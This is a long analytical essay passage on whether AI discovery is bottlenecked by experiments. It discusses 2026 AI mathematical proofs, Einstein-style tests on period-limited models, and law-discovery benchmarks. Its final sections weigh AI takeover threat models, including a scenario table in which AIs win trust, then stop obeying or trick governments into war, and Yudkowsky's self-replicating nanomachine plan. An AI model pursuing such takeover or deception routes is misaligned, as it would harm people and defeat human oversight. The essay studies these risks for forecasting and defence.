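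These are good examples of algorithms that carry over, but most are weaker evidence about sample efficiency. AlphaZero learned chess from about 44 million games against itself, with a perfect record of who won each one. It could do the same in Go because the rules also determine exactly who won. Work at a drug company or a government department doesn't come with such a record. The human brain is a better example, though people bring years of experience to any new job.

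Driving supports both sides of the argument. Transformer notes that a teenager needs about 20 hours of practice to learn to drive, a tiny fraction of what self-driving cars have needed, which shows that far more efficient learning is possible. But AlphaZero mastered chess in four hours, while self-driving cars have taken decades to develop, partly because mistakes on real roads are dangerous and each round of testing is slow.

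Slow feedback limits even an ideal learner. Suppose a business strategy succeeds either 50 or 60 percent of the time, and the learner sees only whether it worked. If the true figure is 60 percent, each attempt gives about 0.03 bits of evidence on average, so collecting ten bits takes around 350 attempts. If each attempt lasts a year, the learner needs 350 years or 350 businesses willing to try the strategy at once. A good learner would need fewer attempts because it would study why each one succeeded or failed. As Reed says, it would still need to take part in the economy, though perhaps only briefly.

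It would also need permission to use companies' data. Many companies refuse to let AI developers train on their data because that could reveal their know-how to competitors. Forethought expects them to accept exclusive deals, in which the resulting AI works only for the company that supplied the data, and thinks competition would make it hard to refuse. Reed thinks companies with such data have far more power than they realize.

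Forethought proposes that developers design a learning method on some digital tasks, then test it on very different ones, such as World of Warcraft, specialized accounting software and badly designed government systems. Reed doubts that anyone in a data center could tell which learning method is best without a varied set of real problems. The proposal partly meets this objection because it includes a few real-world tasks, but most of its digital tasks still give quick feedback.

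A harder test would fix the learning method in advance and then apply it to several unfamiliar jobs in which results take weeks to arrive and few records exist. Testers could compare how much practice it needed with how much a capable new employee needs. If the amounts were similar, most of Reed's case would fail. If engineers had to build a new set of practice tasks for every job, an intelligence explosion in AI research could still happen, but the rest of the economy would follow much more slowly.

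## What AI systems have discovered with and without new data

Mathematics is at the opposite extreme from jobs in which results take weeks to arrive, because it needs no laboratory and a computer can check a finished proof exactly. Thought alone should therefore be most likely to produce rapid discoveries in mathematics, and it did so in the second half of 2026.

### Navier–Stokes in 88 hours

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, nobody knew whether a fluid that obeys them could start out moving smoothly and reach infinite speed in a finite time. This question was one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which carry $1 million each. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that a fluid can do this. The proof describes a vortex that spirals inward, stretches and speeds up under a smooth outside force, while its energy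 stays finite.

About 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem and finished 88 hours after OpenAI launched the first of them. Another model then took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The agents wrote roughly 130 billion tokens, or perhaps 100 billion words. Saying that much at 150 words a minute, 40 hours a week, would take a person about 5,500 years. That is far less than the 60 million years of thought that each grid could get from potential Einsteins in *That Alien Message*, but it means AI can now do thousands of years' worth of work on one problem in under a week.

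The agents had a great deal of existing information and human help. They could read a stored copy of the internet and run code, and OpenAI's staff steered them. About 100 agents had already settled a similar question about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours, so the staff moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. The staff also used an AI tool to share the best ideas from one group of agents with another.

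Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* notes that the result is controversial. OpenAI began the project after hearing a rumor that someone had solved two Millennium problems. The rumor turned out to be about Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had solved a related problem. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was released, though it can't rule out that anonymized data from their use of its products helped improve its models. Even a rumor that contains no proof is useful, because people put more resources into a problem once they believe it can be solved.

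None of the agents measured a fluid. The proof is about the equations, which treat a fluid as continuous, but real water consists of molecules and can't move infinitely fast. The proof therefore identifies a situation in which the equations stop describing water. It doesn't show how water behaves there, which depends on the molecules.

### Twelve trillion examples and one proof

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, states that all the important zeros of a certain function lie on a single line. This would mean that the prime numbers are spread about as evenly as they can be. By 2020, computers had checked more than 12 trillion of these zeros and found all of them on the line.

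More checking would never have settled the matter. The Mertens conjecture, a related claim about a running total that depends on the prime factors of whole numbers, has also held in every case checked. Mathematicians proved it false in 1985, but they still haven't found a number for which it fails.

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but had found a new related result in the attempt. On November 20, Alpöge released a proof of it that he had found with Claude. He chose the general approach, which borrows from the proof of an easier version of the hypothesis, and Claude found steps he hadn't expected. According to a *Quanta* comparison summarized in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), Alpöge and Claude needed months of repeated work with expert guidance, whereas most of the 377 results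 OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt.

Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean code, without a readable paper. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof and explained the four checks behind that decision. First, the formal statement has to mean what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. Experts had already vetted it because it was part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library. Second, the code has to compile, and dozens of people reported that it did. Third, the code has to prove that exact statement and not a similar one, so two programs compared the statement it proves with Mathlib's. Fourth, the checking software has to be sound. Several checkers by different programmers accepted the proof, and two of those checkers have been proved, assuming standard set theory, never to accept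 a false proof.

*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a separate check of all 175,187 files on university servers, which found no errors. Five days after Alpöge's release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite the proof in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. The length of the first version was therefore a very poor measure of the argument's complexity. People still don't understand the argument well. Rubinstein's 265-page guide, written with help from several AI models, relies on thirteen claims that it doesn't prove.

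An ideal reasoner would have learned nothing from any of this, because it would have been certain of the Riemann hypothesis from the start. Real machines are quickly getting closer to the ideal in this respect, but a proof doesn't show how much they learn from one more observation.

Kelly's remark that an AI without experiments can have thoughts but not results is wrong about mathematics, where correct reasoning is enough to produce a result. This does not affect his claim about aging. The 377 results suggest that many mathematical problems were open only because nobody had thought about them well enough or long enough. But their number is little evidence about biology, because a solvable mathematical problem can stay open only for lack of thought, while a biological problem can also stay open for lack of data.

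### Proving the right thing

The 1954 Yang–Mills theory describes every fundamental force except gravity. Physicists use it all the time, but mathematicians had never proved that the exact quantum version makes sense. 4gravitons (2026) explains in *Yang-Mills Exists* that physicists managed well without a proof because they had well-tested approximations and simulations. Few people worked on the problem because it seemed too difficult and not very urgent.

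In October 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists and gave it to a committee chaired by the Nobel Prize-winning physicist David Gross. In November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) reported in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that the proof had passed their tests. They write that a computer can determine whether such a proof is valid, so the hard part is deciding whether it proves the theorem that OpenAI announced. The formal theorem was at first slightly too weak to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory, and the committee had to write stronger tests. The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work on which the proof depends.

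Mathematicians have agreed on a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis, but not on one for Yang–Mills theory. A flawless proof of the wrong statement would pass every automatic check, so someone who understands the subject has to read the statement.

A theory of nature has to be true as well as consistent. Newton's theory of gravity is mathematically consistent but less accurate than Einstein's. The new proof solves the first part of another Millennium problem and is a great achievement, but it gives physicists little reason to change their predictions.

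### A belief that turned out to be false

OpenAI announced two more results the same day in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. One was a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 claim that waves can stay extremely focused only briefly. Human mathematicians had proved it in two dimensions in 2019. OpenAI's models proved it in every dimension on October 18, using a new auxiliary equation, and had a Lean version the next day. The proof also settles the Kakeya conjecture, about how little space is needed to turn a needle, which people had not proved in three dimensions until 2025.

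The other result is more relevant to what a superintelligence could compute. Logic puzzles with *n* yes-or-no unknowns are a standard example of NP-hard problems. The exponential time hypothesis is that any method that solves all such puzzles needs at least about *c*^*n* steps, for some fixed number *c* greater than 1. Yang Liang (2026) reported for the Chinese site DoNews that hundreds of papers had assumed the hypothesis was true. OpenAI's system proved that it is false, so for every *c* above 1, however close to 1, some method needs fewer than about *c*^*n* steps.

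For a puzzle with 1,000 unknowns, 1.3^*n* is about 10^114 and 1.01^*n* is about 21,000. These figures make the discovery look more useful than it is, because they ignore fixed overhead that could be enormous. Finding practical methods will take a lot more work, and the puzzles are still NP-hard. Even so, a widely accepted limit on computation turned out not to exist, which is a reason for caution about other unproved limits.

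### A formula from six cases

AI had already contributed to theoretical physics in February 2026. Gluons are particles that carry the strong nuclear force, and physicists describe their collisions with amplitudes, numbers that determine how likely each outcome is. Physicists found that one kind of amplitude, which textbooks had treated as zero, is not zero under certain conditions. They calculated it by hand for up to six gluons, but the expressions became too long to manage.

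GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, simplified the expressions, noticed a pattern and proposed a formula for any number of gluons. A version of the model with extra software then reasoned for about 12 hours and arrived at the same formula with a proof. Huschenbeth (2026), in *OpenAI Result in Theoretical Physics*, quotes OpenAI calling this a "formal proof" and asks whether OpenAI meant a proof written in Lean.

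A pattern that holds in the first few cases can easily fail later. If every pair of points on a circle is joined by a straight line, the lines divide the circle into at most 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions for one to five points. Six points give at most 31 regions, not the 32 that continued doubling would give. In mathematics, a proof removes the risk of such an error, but someone who extrapolates from measurements has to accept that risk or collect more data.

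Anthropic (2026) pointed out in a research roundup that humans had made the main discovery, that the amplitude is nonzero, and that the paper would have been interesting even without the simple formula. People also identified the problem, and the model simplified and generalized their results. This work required no new measurements, because both the amplitude and the formula follow from an existing theory.

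### The Einstein test

Having a machine repeat a famous discovery is the obvious way to test whether it can do more than work out the consequences of accepted theories. In *The Einstein Test* (2025), David Benrimoh and colleagues propose giving an AI only what people knew before a celebrated insight and checking whether it reaches that insight itself. They would regard success as a strong sign of superintelligence.

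Willison quotes a specific version of this test from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who suggested checking whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. The difficulty of the test depends largely on the cutoff year.

| Records end in | What they already contain | What is left to find |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | Maxwell's equations, Mercury's orbit, the equality of inertial and gravitational mass, curved geometry | Special relativity, the link between gravity and acceleration, gravity as curved spacetime, the final equations |
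| 1911 | All of the above, special relativity, and Einstein's link between gravity and acceleration | Gravity as curved spacetime, the final equations |
| 1930 | The finished theory | Nothing |

Einstein published the link between gravity and acceleration in 1907 and returned to it in 1911. In Smolin's account, this insight guided everything else. A model with Hassabis's cutoff could read about it, so passing the test would be less impressive than it sounds, although the model would still have to do the work that took Einstein four more years.

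The test also includes only discoveries that somebody made from the records of the time, so the data were sufficient in every case. A perfect score therefore wouldn't show how often data are insufficient. A better test would include some questions that the records couldn't answer. For example, a good reasoner given the physics of 1867 should decline to say what atoms are made of, instead of proposing whirling rings in a fluid. Einstein would have failed such a test with his later search for a unified theory.

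### Models that have read only old books

Michael Hla has built small language models that could take a version of the test. The main one, GPT-1900, has 3.29 billion parameters and was trained on 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900. Hla then trained it further on old physics texts and then on conversations, so that it could answer questions.

The last stage was reinforcement learning on contradictions. According to *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, one of Hla's descriptions of the models, the model was given evidence about the photoelectric effect, the glow of hot bodies and radioactive decay, and had to work out why nineteenth-century physics can't explain it. This version scored 0.58 on Hla's physics test, and a later one did better. Recognizing that a theory fails is important, but much easier than finding its replacement. Many physicists in 1900 knew that their theories couldn't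 explain the glow of hot bodies, but developing quantum mechanics took another quarter of a century.

Knowledge from after 1900 can get into such a model in several ways, most obviously through the training text. According to *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the standard base model was trained on some later data, so Hla trained another from scratch on more strictly selected text. The physics texts for *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)* ran up to 1905. In December 1900, Max Planck explained the glow of hot bodies using packets of energy, so those texts may have contained the answer to one of the model's test questions.

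Hindsight is harder to remove from the choice of questions. Suppose physicists in 1900 had 1,000 unexplained results, most of which led nowhere. Picking out the three that would overturn physics takes about 27 bits of information. A modern person who writes prompts about those three has already made that selection for the model. Telling the model that the old physics fails is another hint, since a physicist in 1900 had to consider that the experiments might be wrong.

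Rewards can leak even more information. The model had been through 385 rounds of reinforcement learning. If a grader with knowledge of modern physics marked 100 answers right or wrong in each round, the grades could have conveyed up to 38,500 bits. Hla also chose this version because it scored highest on the test, so the score overstates the model's ability.

A failure would be just as hard to interpret. GPT-1900 is tiny by current standards, and it was trained on less than 1/400 as much text as a model trained on 10 trillion tokens. Nobody would expect a modern model of that size to make discoveries in modern physics. A bigger model alone wouldn't solve the problem, because there isn't much old text. *GPT-1905*, a sister model, was trained on about 40 billion tokens from books and newspapers published before 1905. A fair Einstein test therefore requires a machine that can learn a great deal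 from little text, and whether such a machine is possible is in dispute.

*Introducing talkie* describes a larger model, with 13 billion parameters, trained only on text from before 1931. Its developers call such models free of contamination by construction. Hla's experience suggests that this holds only if every document is dated correctly and no later editor added a preface or footnote. Talkie can't be used for Hassabis's test, because books from the 1920s discuss relativity. But its training text contains nothing about digital computers, so its developers showed it a few Python programs and asked it to write new ones. It wrote some simple programs correctly, though it did far worse than models trained on the web. This is a small case of a model learning something new from a handful of examples, relying almost entirely on what it had already learned about language and arithmetic.

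### Finding a hidden law

Researchers can avoid the problem of contaminated history by generating observations from a law they know and seeing whether a machine finds it.

In 2025 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits, and it learned to predict the planets' positions very accurately. They then trained it a little more to output the force on each planet and looked for the formula that best matched its answers. The correct formula is Newton's inverse-square law, but they got a different, nonsensical formula for each sample of solar systems.

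The data were sufficient to find the law. Three positions of a planet at regular intervals give its acceleration, just as three frames do for an apple, and here the positions came from a simulation. Doubling the distance from a star cuts the acceleration to a quarter under an inverse-square law and to an eighth under an inverse-cube law, so the two are easy to tell apart. The model failed to find the law because nothing in its training required one. It could predict the next position well enough with some collection of shortcuts for different kinds of orbit.

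In 2022, Pablo Lemos and colleagues recovered Newton's law of gravitation from 30 years of data on the real solar system. They built Newton's second and third laws of motion into their network, along with the assumption that physics is the same in every place and direction. A separate program then searched for a short formula that described the forces the network had learned. They didn't have to supply the masses of the planets. Their model needed far less data than Vafa's and, unlike Vafa's, found the right law, mostly because it started with a much stronger prior.

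Neither system could choose what to observe, but NewtonBench, a 2025 benchmark, lets language models run their own simulated experiments. The developers altered a familiar law in each simulated world, for example by changing how quickly a force weakens with distance. A model can't answer from memory, because no textbook contains the altered law. The best models of the time often succeeded in simple worlds but did worse in more complicated ones, and even slight noise in the measurements lowered their accuracy. Those models are now more than a year old, and their successors would probably do better.

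Programs that search for formulas have a longer history. In 2009 Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson, then at Cornell University, published the equation finder that became Nutonian's program. It started from random formulas, kept the ones that fit the data best, and altered and combined them. It was looking for quantities that stay constant as a system moves, and had to avoid ones that are constant for trivial reasons, such as sin²θ + cos²θ. So it tested whether a formula predicted how the measurements change together. For a pendulum at angle θ with angular speed ω, a quantity *f* that stays constant during the swing must satisfy

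$$\frac{d\omega}{d\theta}=-\frac{\partial f/\partial\theta}{\partial f/\partial\omega}$$

The pendulum's energy passes this test, but so does the square of its energy. The program selected among such formulas partly by how short they were.

Schmidt and Lipson wrote that their program needed no prior knowledge of physics. Christopher Hillar and Friedrich Sommer objected in 2012 that its rule for scoring formulas implicitly contained Newton's second law and Hamilton's equations, which are general laws of motion. People also steered the search in simpler ways. The kind of law the program found depended on whether they gave it positions, velocities or accelerations, and it found the law of the double pendulum several times faster once they supplied terms from the single pendulum. The objection is sound, but it doesn't make the program useless, because physicists also approach a new system already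 knowing the laws of motion.

### Whether a language model could invent a theory

In *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) think AI is moving away from the kind of work Einstein did. Early programs such as Schmidt and Lipson's looked for explicit equations, while recent successes such as AlphaFold and GraphCast predict very well but explain little. Physics developed in the opposite direction. If the trend continues, they argue, AI may become extremely good at prediction and still struggle to propose a serious theory of quantum gravity. They think AI lacks the ability to ask the right questions and invent principles that can guide a new theory.

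The results of 2026 don't fit the supposed trend very well. GPT-5.2's formula and the autumn proofs are explicit arguments, though some are too long for anyone to have read. The results do fit the point about questions. Riemann posed his own problem, the Clay Mathematics Institute chose the other two Millennium problems, and physicists asked about the gluons. The modest exception is Claude's new result in August, a by-product that nobody had requested. Anthropic says Claude offered to write it up as a paper.

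Einstein described his method as a cycle of leaping intuitively from experience to axioms, deducing predictions from the axioms, and testing the predictions against experience. Some researchers concede that a language model could do the deductive part of general relativity if given Einstein's axioms, but they doubt that it could make the intuitive leap. They think there were too few data in 1915 for anyone to infer the axioms.

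But Einstein had the same data. If they were too few for induction, his sense of what laws are like supplied the rest, and a machine could have that sense too. It might also replace part of the leap with search. If 10,000 agents each worked out the consequences of 100 candidate principles, they would cover a million principles, which would supply about 20 of the 29.3 bits in Yudkowsky's illustration. The agents' sense of what laws are like would only have to supply the other nine or so, by making the right principle about 660 times as likely to come up as an average one. Agents could then reject most of the wrong candidates by comparing them with Newton's theory and Mercury's orbit.

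The disproof of the exponential time hypothesis is good evidence that language models can do more than recombine what most people have already written, because the literature overwhelmingly treated the hypothesis as true. But the system did not have to change the axioms of mathematics to disprove it. Einstein had to give up assumptions about space and time that physicists used as axioms, and no AI result of 2026 required anything like that.

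*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky as saying that the methods behind the proof should generalize to "anything you can definitely test," including building better AI. It also notes that a week before the proof appeared, forecasters still expected it in 2035. Such a large error is a good reason to distrust confident predictions of slow progress.

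How far the methods generalize probably depends on how easily results can be tested. Lean rejects wrong proofs without risk or noise, so agents can fail millions of times and still recognize a success. Training a new AI model also gives a definite score, but each attempt is expensive and its result depends partly on luck. In Epoch's test, two models given such a score to improve fell well short of a human invention, though they were weaker than the system that solved Navier–Stokes. Theories of quantum gravity are even harder to test because rival theories mostly differ under conditions that no existing instrument can reach, so agents could propose many consistent theories and have no way to choose between them.

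In biology, existing data is enough to solve some problems but not others. AI agents found an enzyme system that resembles CRISPR using only existing records, but researchers will have to test the enzymes in cells or test tubes to learn what they do.

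## What the disagreement changes in scenarios of catastrophe

An AI whose plan to harm people relied on a new technology would also need to test that technology. The importance of the dispute about discovery therefore depends on what the AI has to invent.

*Contra EY* (2022), a reply to Yudkowsky, sorts the ways an AI might destroy humanity roughly along this line. People could already bring about some of them without AI, for example by starting a nuclear war. Others need new technology, which takes a lot of trial and error. This leaves out plans that need no new science but that people couldn't carry out, such as putting millions of copies of one mind in charge of a country's offices. A fuller sorting looks like this:

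| Scenario | What the AI has to discover | What else it needs | If discovery is slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI secretly designs self-copying nanomachines and uses them before anyone reacts | A new technology that works almost at the first attempt | A few unwitting helpers | The plan takes years longer or fails |
| Robots replace human workers, so AIs no longer need people | Many improvements to existing machines | Factories, materials and energy | The plan takes longer |
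| AIs run companies, armies and government offices, then stop obeying | Little or nothing | Access and trust | Little changes |
| A small group uses AI to seize power | Little or nothing | Control of many AI copies | Little changes |
| An AI tricks governments into a war | Nothing | Influence over a few decisions | Nothing changes |

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* likewise treats a takeover by whoever controls superintelligence as a separate danger from a takeover by AI. *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others, combines several rows of the table. In one of its endings, AIs win the trust of governments and build up a robot workforce before they turn on people.

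### Nanotechnology designed by thought

Molecular nanotechnology would build machines molecule by molecule. Yudkowsky (2022) uses it as his main example in *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. As in the scenario Kelly quotes, an AI orders proteins from commercial laboratories and uses them to make a simple factory. In this version, an unwitting person does the manual work. The factory builds better machines, which copy themselves, spread around the world and kill everybody at once.

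This plan leaves almost no room for failed prototypes. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, part of the online resources for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, calls the task "mostly like a cognitive challenge" and guesses that the testing phase could be fairly short. As evidence that such machines are possible, it cites living things such as algae, which are tiny solar-powered factories that can double in number in less than a day. It argues that a good engineer should be able to improve on evolution's designs, much as airplanes carry far more than birds, because evolution can improve a design only through small steps that each help.

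Algae prove that self-copying machines can exist, but they are not evidence of how fast anyone could design a new kind. *Grey goo is unlikely* also gives reasons to doubt that nanomachines could easily outdo life. For example, a machine made largely of a rare material would have trouble finding enough of it to make copies, as algae and bacteria often do with iron.

### What happened in the laboratory

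Yudkowsky called his machines "diamondoid bacteria." In *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*, titotal (2023) examined the closest real research, which aimed to build diamond-like structures by pushing atoms into place. A group of mostly theorists began this work in the early 2000s and hoped to have nanofactories on the market by 2030.

The theorists simulated a tool that would put two carbon atoms on a diamond surface and then let go. In one set of simulations, the best version failed four times out of five. In a later, more advanced simulation, it succeeded every time, which titotal found hard to believe.

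An experiment could have settled the matter, but only one laboratory team joined the project. Its leader, the physicist Philip Moriarty, told titotal that ten months of work had produced only a few poor images of a diamond surface. Without good images, the team couldn't tell whether the atoms had landed in the right place, so it switched to silicon. Part of the trouble was that diamond damages the microscope's tip, which is slow to repair, and a theorist could easily overlook a problem like that.

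titotal guesses that this kind of nanotechnology is at least 60 years away at the current pace, if it is possible at all. Earlier forecasts were far too optimistic. In 1999, Yudkowsky expected it by 2010.

What one small team did in ten months is weak evidence of what a superintelligence could do. The two simulations are more informative, because they show that the available theory led to opposite conclusions about the first step.

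### Whether a design could work the first time

*Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process*, a post by the pseudonymous writer dankrad (2023), argues that an AI might learn from much less data than people need but would still need some. An experienced engineer can design a circuit board that works the first time because other people have already tested every chip on it, but nobody has a stock of well-tested parts for nanomachines. The AI couldn't easily hide its experiments inside other research, because experiments on unrelated subjects wouldn't show how nanomachines behave.

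Yudkowsky replied to dankrad that skeptics had also been wrong about protein folding. AlphaFold 2 learned from an archive of experiments, and no similar archive exists for nanomachines. But part of Yudkowsky's argument doesn't need one, because a designer can choose the cases that are easiest to predict.

One reader of dankrad's post objected that small errors would still build up over a long design. Another replied that a superintelligence could include several mechanisms for each job, so the design would still work if most of them failed. To use invented numbers, suppose a machine needs 100 new parts, each with an 80 percent chance of working as designed. The chance that all of them work is about one in five billion. With four versions of every part, only one of which has to work, the chance rises to 85 percent.

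That calculation assumes the four versions fail independently. If the AI designed them all with a simulation that leaves out some force, they could fail together. If each part had a 5 percent chance of this, the whole machine's chance of working would fall back below 1 percent.

Someone who runs a molecular nanotechnology company said in an online debate that simulations of diamond-building reactions that were practical to run had made precise predictions that turned out wrong in the laboratory. Defenders of Yudkowsky's view answer that an AI could test its simulations against published measurements, such as how water behaves as it heats up, which depends on a huge number of interacting molecules. This would catch some shared errors without new experiments. It would help less with surfaces and conditions that nobody has measured, and a new kind of machine is likely to involve some of those.

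### A million superintelligences

In the comments on titotal's post, Kokotajlo objected that the failures of human researchers are beside the point. He wanted to know whether a million superintelligences could develop nanotechnology within a few years. His wild guess was a 50 percent chance of some very powerful nanofactory, but only a 5 percent chance of one made of diamond-like material. titotal thought diamond-like nanofactories had at most a 10 percent chance of being possible at all, but was more than 95 percent sure that some self-copying machine could be more impressive than bacteria.

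Kokotajlo and titotal disagreed mainly about what would slow the AIs down. Kokotajlo expected brilliant ideas to be plentiful and wasn't sure whether experiments or computation would be the scarce resource. titotal expected experiments to be the bottleneck for an AI working in secret. Any people it employed in a laboratory would work at human speed, and before it could do without them, people would have to build an automated laboratory, which would probably take years.

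Kokotajlo answered that the work need not be secret and that people could do the physical work for the AIs. He added that with an obedient nation's help, the AIs might have an automated laboratory within a year or two. titotal asked whether someone in that nation would warn the outside world, and why AIs with such complete control over people would need nanotechnology.

That question points to a weakness in nanotechnology as an explanation of how an AI would take over. An AI working in secret would need few helpers but would get little data. If it had a nation's laboratories, it could collect plenty of data, but it would already have much of the power that nanotechnology was supposed to provide. It might still want the technology later, to replace the people who keep its computers running.

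### A lower bound

Yudkowsky calls his nanotechnology scenario a "lower-bound model." He predicts that an AI would find something at least as effective, not that it would choose nanotechnology. Yudkowsky and Soares say that their guess about nanotechnology isn't critical to their argument, and they deliberately left nanotechnology out of the takeover story in their book. In a comment on titotal's post, Yudkowsky said he now mostly avoids the word "diamondoid," because it makes people think of one particular material that nobody knows how to assemble.

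So refuting the diamond nanomachine example wouldn't refute his overall forecast. But if nobody can show that an AI could develop nanotechnology quickly, the example doesn't set a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do quickly.

Readers of the LessWrong copy of titotal's post argued about how much the failure of one example should count. One compared Yudkowsky to a passenger who keeps saying the ship will sink because its boilers will explode. When an expert shows that the boilers are fine, the passenger says the ship will hit a sandbar instead. This reader argued that the passenger may be right, but listeners should become at least a little less worried. Another reader answered that the real prediction was sabotage by someone very resourceful, and that the boilers were only an illustration.

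If there are ten possible routes to a takeover, each with an independent 20 percent chance of being open, the chance that at least one is open is 89 percent. Ruling out one route lowers that only to 87 percent.

The drop is larger if the routes share a cause. Suppose takeover is equally likely to be easy, with each route 60 percent likely to be open, or hard, with each 5 percent likely. The chance that at least one route is open starts at 70 percent. A route is more than twice as likely to be closed if takeover is hard, so finding a closed one lowers that chance to 56 percent. The first reader is therefore right that a failed example should count for something. It should count for a good deal if the reason it fails would affect other plans too, such as the need for long experiments. However, titotal's evidence makes a quick route through diamond nanomachines look unlikely without ruling it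 out, so the drop should be smaller than in this calculation.

### The world as a chess game

In *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2023) says he thinks chess has misled people about superintelligence. Chess has simple rules and players can see the whole position, so a computer with better algorithms and more computing power can always play better. In most other work, he says, knowledge matters at least as much. A physics student might reach the limits of what people know after 20 textbooks, and reading another 180 wouldn't give her a superhuman understanding of physics. To go further, she would have to make discoveries, which takes much longer.

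Lee thinks invention works as it did for Thomas Edison, who tried 1,600 materials in search of a good light bulb filament. He expects nanotechnology to take years of similar work, with expensive machines and a lot of human help. He also argues that knowledge doesn't transfer well from one field to another. He thinks the best AI for designing rockets will probably come from a rocket company or one of its partners, so no single system will be good enough at everything to take over.

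Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* Lee criticizes, answered the point about trial and error when Lee interviewed him. He argued that a smarter designer would see more possible designs and could choose one that works despite uncertainty, much as Lego bricks fit together without anyone measuring them. This is a good reply for machines made of familiar parts, but someone still has to produce the first reliable parts.

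The best replies to Lee came from readers of his newsletter, Understanding AI. One argued that an AI could still need tests and stay ahead of people, as long as it needed few enough and ran them quickly enough. Engineers already build new kinds of skyscrapers without several prototypes collapsing first. Another reader pointed out that even an AI that never exceeded human ability would be dangerous if millions of tireless copies worked together and could pay or persuade people to help.

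Lee replied that a million fast AIs could design a rocket very quickly, but somebody would still have to build and test it. A supplier might send a part that doesn't match its specifications, and no simulation would reveal that. He also doubted that an AI could persuade people much faster than a human could. People are most easily persuaded by those they know and trust, and a company would become suspicious if a stranger kept asking its staff oddly specific questions.

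Lee's answer about rockets is convincing, but it doesn't apply to an AI that needs no new rocket. His answer about persuasion assumes that the AI is a stranger, but an assistant that has worked at a company for two years already knows the staff and has a reason to ask them detailed questions. His hope that power will stay spread out also has less support than it did in 2023, because companies in very different industries now use the same few general-purpose models.

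### Estimating how long a technology would take

Forecasts of how soon AI could transform technology vary widely. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra expects a fast-growing population of superhuman AIs to develop things like molecular nanotechnology within a year or two. *Contra EY* says an AI would need at least 30 years before it could rely on robots instead of people.

The 30-year figure comes mainly from the history of inventions. The Wright brothers took four years to build their airplane, and mass production took another 23. Einstein's theory of relativity came 40 years before the atomic bomb. But physicists didn't discover nuclear fission until December 1938, and the first bomb exploded less than seven years later. For most of the 40 years, nobody knew there was anything to build. These histories combine the time the work took with the time before anyone started.

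Epoch AI proposes a better method in *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026). It says that researchers have thought hard about how capable AI might become but have done very little to estimate how hard particular technologies are to develop. Under its proposal, engineers would choose a technology, define it exactly, and state their assumptions about the AIs, including how many there are, how fast they think and what machines they control. They would then estimate how long development would take. They could repeat the estimate with AIs that work a hundred times faster to see how much sooner the technology would arrive.

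Epoch AI knows of only one public study like this. Damon Binder designed a simple solar power system for an economy with plenty of robot labor and found that it could double in size within weeks.

For nanotechnology, such a study would have to estimate how many rounds of experiments must happen one after another and how long each round takes. Here is the total time, with thinking counted as instant:

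| Rounds in sequence | Six weeks per round | One week per round | One day per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14 months | 10 weeks | 10 days |
| 100 | 11.5 years | 1.9 years | 3.3 months |
| 1,000 | 115 years | 19 years | 2.7 years |

Cotra's forecast and the 30-year forecast both fit in this table, and nobody has shown which row or column is right. This supports Kokotajlo's advice to consider a very wide range of possibilities.

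Epoch AI expects some people to object that nobody can predict technology so far ahead. It points to the Russian rocket pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who showed in 1903 that liquid fuel could take a rocket into space, 41 years before one got there. Epoch admits that it chose examples that were successful. These examples are also better evidence that engineers can tell what is possible than that they can tell how long it will take. Predicting how long it will take is the harder part of Epoch's proposal.

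Another objection is that people can't model a mind much smarter than their own. Epoch AI answers that people can instead ask what a billion AIs matching the best human experts could do. If those AIs could build nanotechnology in a few years, a billion smarter ones could too. A finding that they would fail wouldn't rule out success by smarter AIs, but it would at least show which extra abilities a superintelligence would need.

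### What slower discovery would give defenders

If nanotechnology takes years of experiments, other people have a chance to notice, because the work needs specialized microscopes, pure materials and trained staff. *My thoughts on nanotechnology strategy research* predicts a long period of development with clear warning signs before advanced nanotechnology. titotal thinks that "if we bother to look," people would have a very good chance of detecting and stopping a hostile project.

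Inspections are more useful the longer a project takes. If inspectors have a 5 percent chance of finding a secret laboratory in any month, they have less than a 2 percent chance of finding it in ten days but an 84 percent chance in three years. If hardly anyone is looking and the monthly chance is 0.1 percent, the chance over three years is only about 4 percent.

To survive, an AI also has to keep its computers running, which takes power plants, chip factories and millions of workers. *Contra EY* illustrates this with a pencil, whose wood, graphite and rubber come from different parts of the world. It also cites an engineer's comment that a new batch of advanced chips takes about 14 to 24 weeks to make, even in a factory that is already running. Hacking a factory's computers isn't enough to switch it to an entirely new product, because people have to move materials, change the machines and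 assemble the parts.

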